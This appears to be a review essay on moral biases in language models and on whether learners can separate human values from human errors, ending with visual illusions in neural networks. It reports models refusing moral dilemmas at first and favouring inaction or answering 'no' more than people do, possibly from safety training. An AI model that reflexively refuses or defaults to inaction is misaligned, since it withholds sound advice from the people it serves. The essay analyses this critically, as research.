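Researchers have also given the dilemmas to language models not specifically trained on them. Goel and colleagues recount that in 2024 Jin and colleagues translated 1,000 trolley dilemmas into more than 100 languages and compared the models' answers with human preferences in different cultures. A 2025 study of 52 models found that larger models came closer to the human average. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused to answer such dilemmas at first.

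The largest of these comparisons, Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), covers 75 versions of language models. Takemoto gave each version 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas and estimated how the nine attributes affected its choices, as Awad's team had done for people. He then measured the Euclidean distance between each model's nine estimates and the human ones.

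Larger models were closer to the human average. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21 percent, and size alone accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Release date made no detectable difference after controlling for size, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the trend may not hold for the much stronger ones released since.

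Takemoto calls this better alignment with human preferences and more reliable moral judgment. The first description is accurate if "human preferences" means the choices that mostly Western internet users made when they could not choose equal treatment, a limitation he partly acknowledges. But being closer to the human average does not show that a model's moral judgment is more reliable. A model that obeyed the German rule and ignored age would be at least 0.49 from that average, even if it matched the users on the other eight attributes. A model could also reduce its distance by learning to prefer executives to homeless people, although most users rejected that preference when they could answer with a slider.

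## Moral biases found in language models

Comparing models with the human average would hide some errors. To find them, researchers need to ask both people and models pairs of questions that ought to receive the same answer.

### Doing nothing and answering "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). These models are now out of date, but later researchers have built on the method. Thirteen dilemmas set good consequences against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

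In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models chose inaction more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this happened whether or not acting meant breaking a rule, so the models were not just following rules. In the other nine dilemmas, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it did not.

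A model that keeps answering "no" may be avoiding action or may just favour the word. To separate the two, Cheung and colleagues reversed the question while leaving the act the same. 404 Media illustrates this with someone whose roommate needs help during an important call. Adding a version in which the call has not yet started gives four questions:

| Situation | Question | Answer of someone who wants to help | Answer of someone who prefers to do nothing | Answer of someone who favours "no" |
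|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help rather than join the call? | Yes | Yes | No |

In a second study, with 474 people, the models again preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them also favoured answering "no". A third study, with 491 people, used everyday quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Dolan adds that people showed no omission bias in these everyday cases, although the models still did.

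Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested more models with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering at the roadside. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer in pain in one version and lets it die in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias. These are some of their results:

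| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Larger models showed less bias than smaller ones of the same family. The rate of omission bias was 49 percent in the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and 11 percent in the version with 70 billion.

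These rates are higher than they would be for moral questions in general. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge scenarios as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only those on which the verdicts conflicted. Across the eight models in their main test, the average rate was about 30 percent on these scenarios but 17 percent on a random sample of all usable pairs. They did not test people, so we cannot tell from the benchmark whether the bias is stronger in models than in people.

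A bigger problem is that "no" always means doing nothing in these questions. A model that answered "no" to everything would get the maximum score for omission bias, even if it had no aversion to acting. GPT-4o, which has the lowest score, was also the only model that did not lean towards "no" in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that the benchmark partly measures a preference for the word "no".

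Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce omission bias by changing the prompt. Asking the eight models to think step by step cut the average rate of omission bias from 30 to 14 percent, but raised action bias from 6 to 14 percent. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then imagine the situation with the default reversed raised omission bias to 57 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has written a first answer in favour of inaction, the rest of its reasoning tends to support that answer.

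### Word, position and verdict

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the yes-no bias into components. He tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models answered questions about 20 dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma is a choice between a course of action with better overall results and one that follows a moral rule.

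Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the course with better results when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

A model that always favours the course has a stance of 1 and a pull of 0. A model that always answers "no" has a stance of 0 and a pull of −1, because it rejects the course in one question and favours it in the other.

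Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning almost always answered "no", with a pull of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". Huang also reversed the order of the two words and attributed −0.70 of this pull to the word itself and −0.21 to its position, since the model tended to choose the answer listed last. He then replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and varied what each label meant. Any remaining pull would be towards affirming or rejecting what the question proposes, which he calls verdict attachment. Sonnet 4.5 had almost none (0.04), so its apparent tendency to reject things was mostly a preference for the word "no".

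GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the opposite pattern. It looked nearly unbiased when the answers were labelled "yes" and "no" (a pull of −0.08), but it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42 when the labels were neutral. Perhaps a pull away from the word "yes" had cancelled a pull towards agreeing. A developer who tested this model only by reversing yes-or-no questions would have missed the largest component of its bias.

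More reasoning reduced some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero and lowered Luna's verdict attachment to 0.22. Every component was small in Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. But all 23 configurations had at least one detectable bias, and the newest models were not consistently better than older ones.

The bias therefore depends heavily on the form of the answer. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the responses. Models from two companies agreed on 99.3 percent of the classifications, and the decisions matched reasonably well with the stances he had estimated separately from numerical ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change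 a model's judgment. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

### Rankings that depend on order

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether models' choices between moral wrongs fit any ranking. If a model treats disloyalty as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than disrespect for authority, it should treat disloyalty as worse than disrespect for authority. Without this property, called transitivity, no ranking of the three can account for the choices.

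The researchers gave five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4), all without reasoning, short descriptions of violations of seven principles. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the models chose which violation was worse. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 choices. Thirty-six sets fitted a single ranking of the principles, but in only eight of these did every choice have a probability of at least 90 percent. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

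Thirty-six of the 60 sets of choices fit a ranking, far more than chance would produce. Seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, while 21 choices between two options can come out in 2,097,152 ways, so random choices would fit a ranking only about once in 416 sets. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the options within each pair changed the ranking or made the choices stop fitting one. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

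When the researchers averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models produced nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people had ranked them in an earlier study. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact because it did not match any of the individual sets. That may be too harsh, since averaging over both orders should cancel a preference for whichever option comes first. Part of the agreement may also come from the examples, because people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the acts of disloyalty at every level. But averaging does not make a model's answer more stable for someone who asks it for advice and gets one answer to a question in one order.

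### Bad smells and bad moods

Incidental disgust has at most a small effect on people's moral judgments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether irrelevant experiences affect models' moral judgments. They collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before unrelated moral questions.

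In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, adding an unpleasant text lowered the probability of choosing the clearly right action by about 30 percentage points on average. But compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most about nine points in any model. Much of the change therefore came from adding irrelevant text of any kind. Unpleasantness had a much larger effect when Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, judged other people's behaviour, as the probability that it would call an everyday act wrong was 53 points higher after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one.

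Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and made it larger in some. Qwen3, also with 4 billion parameters, still connected the irrelevant context to the decision when it reasoned before answering. In one case, it reasoned that someone whose roommate did not value cleanliness might be in a bad mood, and that this could influence the decision. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories in the training text often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour. If so, these models have learned how people describe bad moods, and those descriptions may exaggerate how much bad moods affect moral judgment.

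The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main tests. The experiment included none of the models Huang tested. Larger models may well be even less susceptible, although size did not reduce the effect in every model family.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of language models on 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Superficial edits reversed 7.5 percent of the models' verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 percent that changed when researchers repeated the same question. People were no more consistent when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked them to judge a set of dilemmas twice. Retelling the story from another point of view reversed 24.3 percent of the models' verdicts. Some of those reversals may be justified, because a reader may reasonably trust a narrator less when he is describing his own quarrel.

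### Reproduced, enlarged and new errors

People tend to rate someone's moral character higher if that person has been the victim of a wrong. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), this virtuous-victim effect raised DeepSeek V3.1's ratings by 0.5 points on a nine-point scale, close to the human figure. The effect was larger than in people for ChatGPT 5 Thinking (1.4 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.9 points). None of the models showed the related human tendency to think less of a victim who had earlier consented to something similar.

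People also call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one, even when the person responsible cared about neither. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports it in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, particularly after fine-tuning. Philosophers dispute whether the effect is an error or reflects what "intentional" means.

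The findings can be sorted by how they compare with human judgment, and each kind points to different sources:

| Kind of error | Examples | Likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| People make it and models reproduce it | Knobe effect; virtuous-victim effect in DeepSeek V3.1 | Pretraining text or preference labels |
| People make it and models enlarge it | Omission bias; virtuous-victim effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preference labels, safety training, or always giving the likeliest answer |
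| People make it barely or not at all | Pull of the word "no"; large effects of irrelevant texts | Answer format, side effects of fine-tuning, or patterns in pretraining text |

The boundaries between these kinds are rough. If Dolan is right that people showed no omission bias in the everyday dilemmas, the models' bias is a new error in those dilemmas and an enlarged human one elsewhere. The order effect in Wasson and colleagues' test is also hard to classify, because order affects people's moral judgments too and the researchers did not run the same test on people.

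When a model reproduces a human error, that is weak evidence of where the error came from, because people produce both the text and the labels it learns from. When a model makes the error more often than people do, more explanation is needed, since matching how often people give each answer would only match their error rate. Always choosing the most likely answer would be enough to enlarge some errors, just as always choosing the higher score could turn a slight preference for executives into favoring them in every crash. But this cannot explain the results for dilemmas about the common good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time in both versions, while the models chose it far more often when it required no action.

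Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of data to make it a useful chatbot. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases, but neither bias appeared in the version with only pretraining or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. They concluded that fine-tuning for chatbot use probably causes both biases.

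That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and a pretrained model that answered erratically would also appear to have no consistent bias. Centaur is better evidence because it was trained on human choices and did not acquire even the ordinary human omission bias. However, the experiments it was trained on may have included few dilemmas like these.

Other work gives pretraining a larger role. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, had found stronger biases in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, then fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 biases, such as framing effects and loss aversion. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models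 with the same fine-tuning data.

The two results are compatible. If both sets of instruction data had made models more cautious, swapping the sets would not have revealed this, because every fine-tuned model would have shifted in the same direction. Itzhak and colleagues also used small models, did not study omission bias in moral dilemmas, and did not test training on preference labels. Their experiment shows that pretraining affects which biases a model has, but does not rule out that chatbot training adds a preference for inaction.

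Safety training could produce such a preference by rewarding models for turning down harmful requests. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a related tendency to alignment training. Models interpreted situations more kindly than people did, whatever the language of the prompt, and three of them could not fully drop this tendency when playing malicious characters. But none of these experiments varied safety training while keeping everything else the same, so its contribution is unknown.

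### Inaction as a deliberate policy

A developer could object that an adviser ought to favour inaction. A chatbot usually gets only one side of a story, cannot check the facts, and may give the same bad advice to millions of people. On this view, answering "no" twice about the deer is a consistent policy of not interfering with what others are doing. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure does not show that acting is better than doing nothing.

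Questions that demand a yes or no also prevent a cautious adviser from withholding judgment. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o avoided a clear answer to the switch case in 26 percent of 1,000 attempts, which may have been a reasonable response to a hard question. But when Huang asked models to state a decision in their own words, 97.5 percent of the answers chose one course of action, so requiring a yes or no probably doesn't suppress much caution.

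Non-interference is also sometimes a poor form of caution. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advises against arranging it if it isn't. The patient's condition and the risks are the same in both cases, so at least one of the answers is bad medical advice. An adviser worried about irreversible mistakes would also stop the friend from killing the deer until someone had examined it.

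It is also unclear whether developers intended the preference. Maier told Dolan that the biases arose from training models on what the company and its users considered good behaviour. People who rate one answer at a time may reward caution in each without noticing that the answers add up to a general preference for inaction. Even if a developer chose that preference, it would not justify the yes-no bias. A policy of non-interference gives a model no reason to advise staying on the call when asked whether to leave, but leaving when asked whether to stay.

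## Whether a learner can tell human errors from human values

A developer who wants a model to follow people's values rather than their mistakes has to tell the two apart, but most training data record only what people chose. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit leaves the same record as someone who is happy to smoke every day. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to show that a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values.

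### Many explanations for the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem remains even for a learner that is given what a person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action a number for how much the person values it. The planner, which includes all the person's good sense, bias and carelessness, turns those values into choices, and the learner gets only the choices.

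In Ritov and Baron's flu vaccine example, flu kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. Suppose a parent accepts a vaccine that kills 1 child in 10,000 and refuses one that kills 7. Every row of the table fully explains both choices. The last two columns show what an assistant would do if it pursued that row's values without error.

| What the parent values | How the parent chooses | Assistant's choice if the vaccine kills 1 | Assistant's choice if it kills 7 |
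|---|---|---|---|
| The child's survival | Mistakenly counts vaccine deaths twice, then takes the option that seems best | Vaccinate | Vaccinate |
| The child's survival, but a death from the vaccine really is twice as bad | Takes the best option | Vaccinate | Refuse |
| Making exactly the choices the parent makes | Takes the best option | Vaccinate | Refuse |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Either | Either |
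| The child's death | Mistakenly counts vaccine deaths twice, then takes the option that seems worst for this aim | Refuse | Refuse |

The general proof pairs any set of values with a planner that ignores them and always produces the observed choices. Every such pair fits those choices, so the choices do not rule out any values.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which action is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others shrink when the learner watches an expert in varied environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a proof that if the environments differ enough, a learner can apply the rewards it infers in new ones, even if it cannot fully identify those rewards. But these methods assume that the expert chooses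 well, and without that assumption, more observation may not help.

When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given pair of values and planner. Their argument that this does not help has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the values yields the person's choices, so no pair can be much simpler than the choices themselves.
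2. A parent who values nothing and follows a fixed habit takes hardly any more code to describe than the choices do. This absurd explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A program for a parent who wants the child to live becomes a program for one who wants the child to die if a programmer adds two minus signs, one to the values and one to the planner. Simplicity barely distinguishes between them.
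4. The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, in whom and when.

The fourth step is a conjecture, and the other steps hold only if the programming language can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. But even without the fourth step, the third is a serious problem, because a learner that cannot tell a wish from its opposite is useless as a guide to values.

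People nevertheless work out each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which they did not get from observation alone. These assumptions rule out absurd explanations, such as that the parent wants the child dead, but not the two most plausible ones, which differ only in whether the extra weight on vaccine deaths is an error or a value.

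In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He thought that finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants would still be a wide-open problem. Better prediction does not solve it, because a perfect imitation of a parent who mistakenly refuses a vaccine would refuse it too. To do better than the parent, a system needs a model of which parts of the parent's behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore wrote that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He thought simple error models were good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

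### Learning the biases together with the values

Evans and colleagues built into their model the kinds of error people might make. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

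Someone prone to temptation may set out for a vegetarian café and end up in the doughnut shop on the way. In one example, a simulated diner chose doughnuts on two trips out of three. A model that allowed for temptation still gave a 59 percent probability that the diner preferred the café, because temptation explained all three trips. A model that did not allow for it inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues showed similar routes to 120 people, who also favoured explanations based on temptation.

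The model could also account for the diner's false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant was open. This matters for moral judgments too, since a parent may reject a synthetic vitamin only because she thinks it is dangerous. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) found that standard methods of learning from human feedback can wrongly treat a misconception about how the world works as a preference.

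Knowing the form of the bias may still not be enough to infer a person's values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally does not contain enough information to work out the best policy for them. In ethics the problem starts earlier, because a researcher who lists omission bias among the possible errors has already taken a side on whether it is one.

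Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the form of the bias from data. They simulated 12 kinds of decision-maker, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, that moved around small grids in search of rewards. A neural network had to learn how each one planned and what it wanted. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the network's conclusions:

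| What the learner assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker chooses perfectly | 67.0% |
| The decision-maker chooses better options more often | 79.7% |
| Nothing about the bias, but it knows the true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| The decision-maker is close to perfect, with room to learn a bias | 86.4% |
| Nothing about the bias or the rewards | 2.6% |

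All the methods that learned a bias also assumed that a decision-maker plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about the results, because the network's approximate planning lost more performance than learning the bias gained. For a decision-maker with no bias, exact planning achieved 98.1 percent, while their methods achieved about 87 percent.

The two assumptions that helped the learner are hard to apply to moral judgment. The moral equivalent of known rewards would be questions with agreed answers, which rarely include the disputed cases. Assuming that people are close to perfect is reasonable for most of everyday morality, but a learner that assumes this will by default treat any stable, widespread judgment as a value, even a shared mistake.

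Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, brought in knowledge of biases from outside the labels. They asked a language model to estimate the probability D that a label reflected a known bias, such as the fallacy in the Linda problem, and gave the label a reliability of

1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which they began to distrust a label and k sets how sharply the reliability falls. With a k of 10 and a θ of 0.5, for illustration, a label with a D of 0.9 has a reliability of about 0.02, and one with a D of 0.1 has about 0.98. Three people who commit the fallacy then count for far less than one who avoids it. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often, even though biased labels outnumbered correct ones by three to one in the main experiments.

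Horter and colleagues simulated those biased labels and used questions with known answers to set k and θ. They also needed 20 checked examples of each bias, because the language model sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards. Their method suits mistakes like the Linda fallacy, which people can recognise by a rule they accept. Tuning it on the footbridge case would require first deciding whether refusing to push is a bias.

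### What people say about their own judgments

People also leave a much richer record than their choices alone. They apologise, complain that a question tricked them, dispute each other's judgements, and write books about cognitive biases. A language model trained on this record may represent both a common first reaction and the view that people reach on reflection, and a developer could ask for the reflective view.

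Talk is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also covers it. A learner with a perverse enough model of how a person plans could treat every apology as a lie. But the learner needs only one modest assumption to get started, that a person's sincere second thoughts are usually a better guide to their values than the choice they regret. The proof shows that some such assumption is necessary, but gives no reason to think this one is bad.

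Armstrong and Mindermann object, more practically, that people's assessments of their own rationality are unstable and can change with the order of questions. In a study by Paul Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The view a learner records as someone's considered judgment therefore depends partly on which arguments that person happened to hear.

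This matters little for the Moral Machine users' preference for executives over homeless people, which most people rejected when they could choose equal treatment. A learner that had both kinds of answer, and gave more weight to people's stated policy than to their forced choices, would classify the preference as a mistake without needing a theory of justice.

The same assumption fails on the footbridge case. Many people refuse to push the man, hear the arguments for pushing him, and still refuse. Philosophers have carefully defended and attacked that judgment, and a language model can learn to reproduce the arguments on both sides. If a developer asks for the view most people hold after reflection, the answer will probably be that pushing is wrong, and a utilitarian will say that the model has learned both the error and the rationalizations for it. Even one person's statements may not show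 whether a judgment is an error or a value. Kahneman could not justify his own reaction to the case, but he trusted it more than the theory that opposed it.

Some researchers want to collect reflective judgments directly. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes that a language model talk with each user and prompt them to examine their values before a system learns their preferences. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about what is right rather than the final standard, and suggests that language models could support a computational version of reflective equilibrium.

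These proposals would probably remove some errors, but reflection alone removes few. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were just as susceptible to order and wording when the researchers made them stop and think. People more often reject a mistaken judgment when they see two cases that expose the mistake, as with the two robbery victims, so a conversation that presents such pairs should work better than one that only asks people to think harder.

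A conversation can also create the view it is supposed to uncover. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some annotators have no opinion on a question but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, so reflection has no hidden value to reveal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with an AI system partly constructs people's preferences, so a system could satisfy everyone by shaping what they want. Developers could test for this by having similar people talk to different language models. If people's considered views depended on which model they had talked to, those views would be poor evidence of what they had valued beforehand.

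### Rulers and further judgments

Suppose a developer trains an image model to pick the longer of two lines, using pictures that people have labelled by eye. The model will learn to label a line with splayed strokes at its ends as longer than an equal line with arrowheads. If the same people label the test pictures, the model will also pass the test. But the developer can measure the lines at any time, discover the mistake and replace the labels.

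The developer of a value model has no such measurement. Halpern and Micha (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model matters only insofar as training against it produces behaviour aligned with human judgments. The judgments used to test that behaviour may be better than those in the training data, because people had more time, more facts or both cases in front of them. But the test will count any mistake people still make under those conditions as the right answer.

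### Visual illusions in artificial networks

Correct labels do not always prevent an illusion. *The Müller-Lyer illusion in a computational model of biological object recognition* describes a model that learned to sort lines into long and short with more than 90 percent accuracy, but misjudged Müller-Lyer figures much as people do. Its training included no human reports of the illusion and no natural images, so it had no experience of rooms or buildings. That leaves the task and the model's structure, which imitates part of the brain's visual system, as possible sources of the illusion.

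In other networks, natural images may have contributed to the illusion. Ward (2019), in *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network trained only to name the objects in photographs. She compared its internal response to an illusion with its responses to plain lines of different lengths. The network underestimated the line with arrowheads by 37 percent and the line with splayed strokes by 5 percent, so the illusion had the same direction as in people but not the same sizes. The network showed no Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer.

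In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues trained small networks to remove noise or blur from photographs. The training target was always the original photograph, so human judgments played no part. When the networks were given pictures in which identical greys look different to people, their output shifted in the same direction as human perception in about 80 percent of cases. The researchers suggested that such illusions may arise in any system that performs basic visual tasks in natural surroundings. But a much deeper network for removing noise failed to reproduce three of their five brightness illusions and showed the other two only faintly, so the illusions are not inevitable.

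An illusion can also exist inside a network without affecting its output. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) found that all six noise-removing models they tested had internal signals that responded to illusions, and that three models with other training objectives had weaker ones. Inserting these signals while a model generated a picture did not measurably change the pixels.

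These experiments suggest that a model can share a human error without having copied it from people. It can learn a shortcut on its own if the shortcut works on nearly all the training examples, and moral heuristics also work in most cases. A value model might therefore learn a moral heuristic from ordinary cases, even if its few labels for unusual cases were correct.

Vision-language models learn from text as well as pictures, including many explanations of famous illusions, so their answers about illusions may come from human reports. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 answered correctly on about 91.7 percent of standard illusions, but on only 4.5 percent when the figures were altered so that the correct answer changed. Without the patterns that cause the illusions, the corresponding change reduced accuracy only from 96.6 to 52.2 percent. GPT-5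 had apparently learned the textbook answer, that the two things are equal, and repeated it when they plainly weren't. The cause differed between model families, and some of the Qwen models seemed simply to have poor vision. A value model could similarly learn the approved answers to well-known moral puzzles without learning to recognise the same mistakes elsewhere.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions. When asked about a physical fact, such as which line was actually longer, the models gave the illusory answer 0.4 to 13 percent of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusory answer 71 to 89 percent of the time, even though the question had just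 stated the truth.

Some of these answers depended on the drawings. When Watanabe reversed the features that cause an illusion, Sonnet's answers usually reversed too. Of the answers it gave with reasoning that named a side, 85 percent named the side people would choose. Other answers seem to have come from recognising a famous figure. In the Kanizsa triangle, notches in the surrounding shapes make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When the notches are turned outwards, people no longer see the triangle, but the models still reported one at least 90 percent of the time. Watanabe concluded that the data cannot show whether the models have something like the human illusion or have learned how people describe such pictures.

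Either way, the models' answers distinguished appearance from physical fact, depending on how the question was worded. A developer could likewise ask a language model whether an act feels wrong and then whether it is wrong, and might get different answers. Watanabe could check the answers about physical fact because the program that drew the lines had set their lengths. A developer could check an answer about executives and homeless people against what people say they want cars to do. For the footbridge case, the developer would have only the verdicts of people who disagree about it.
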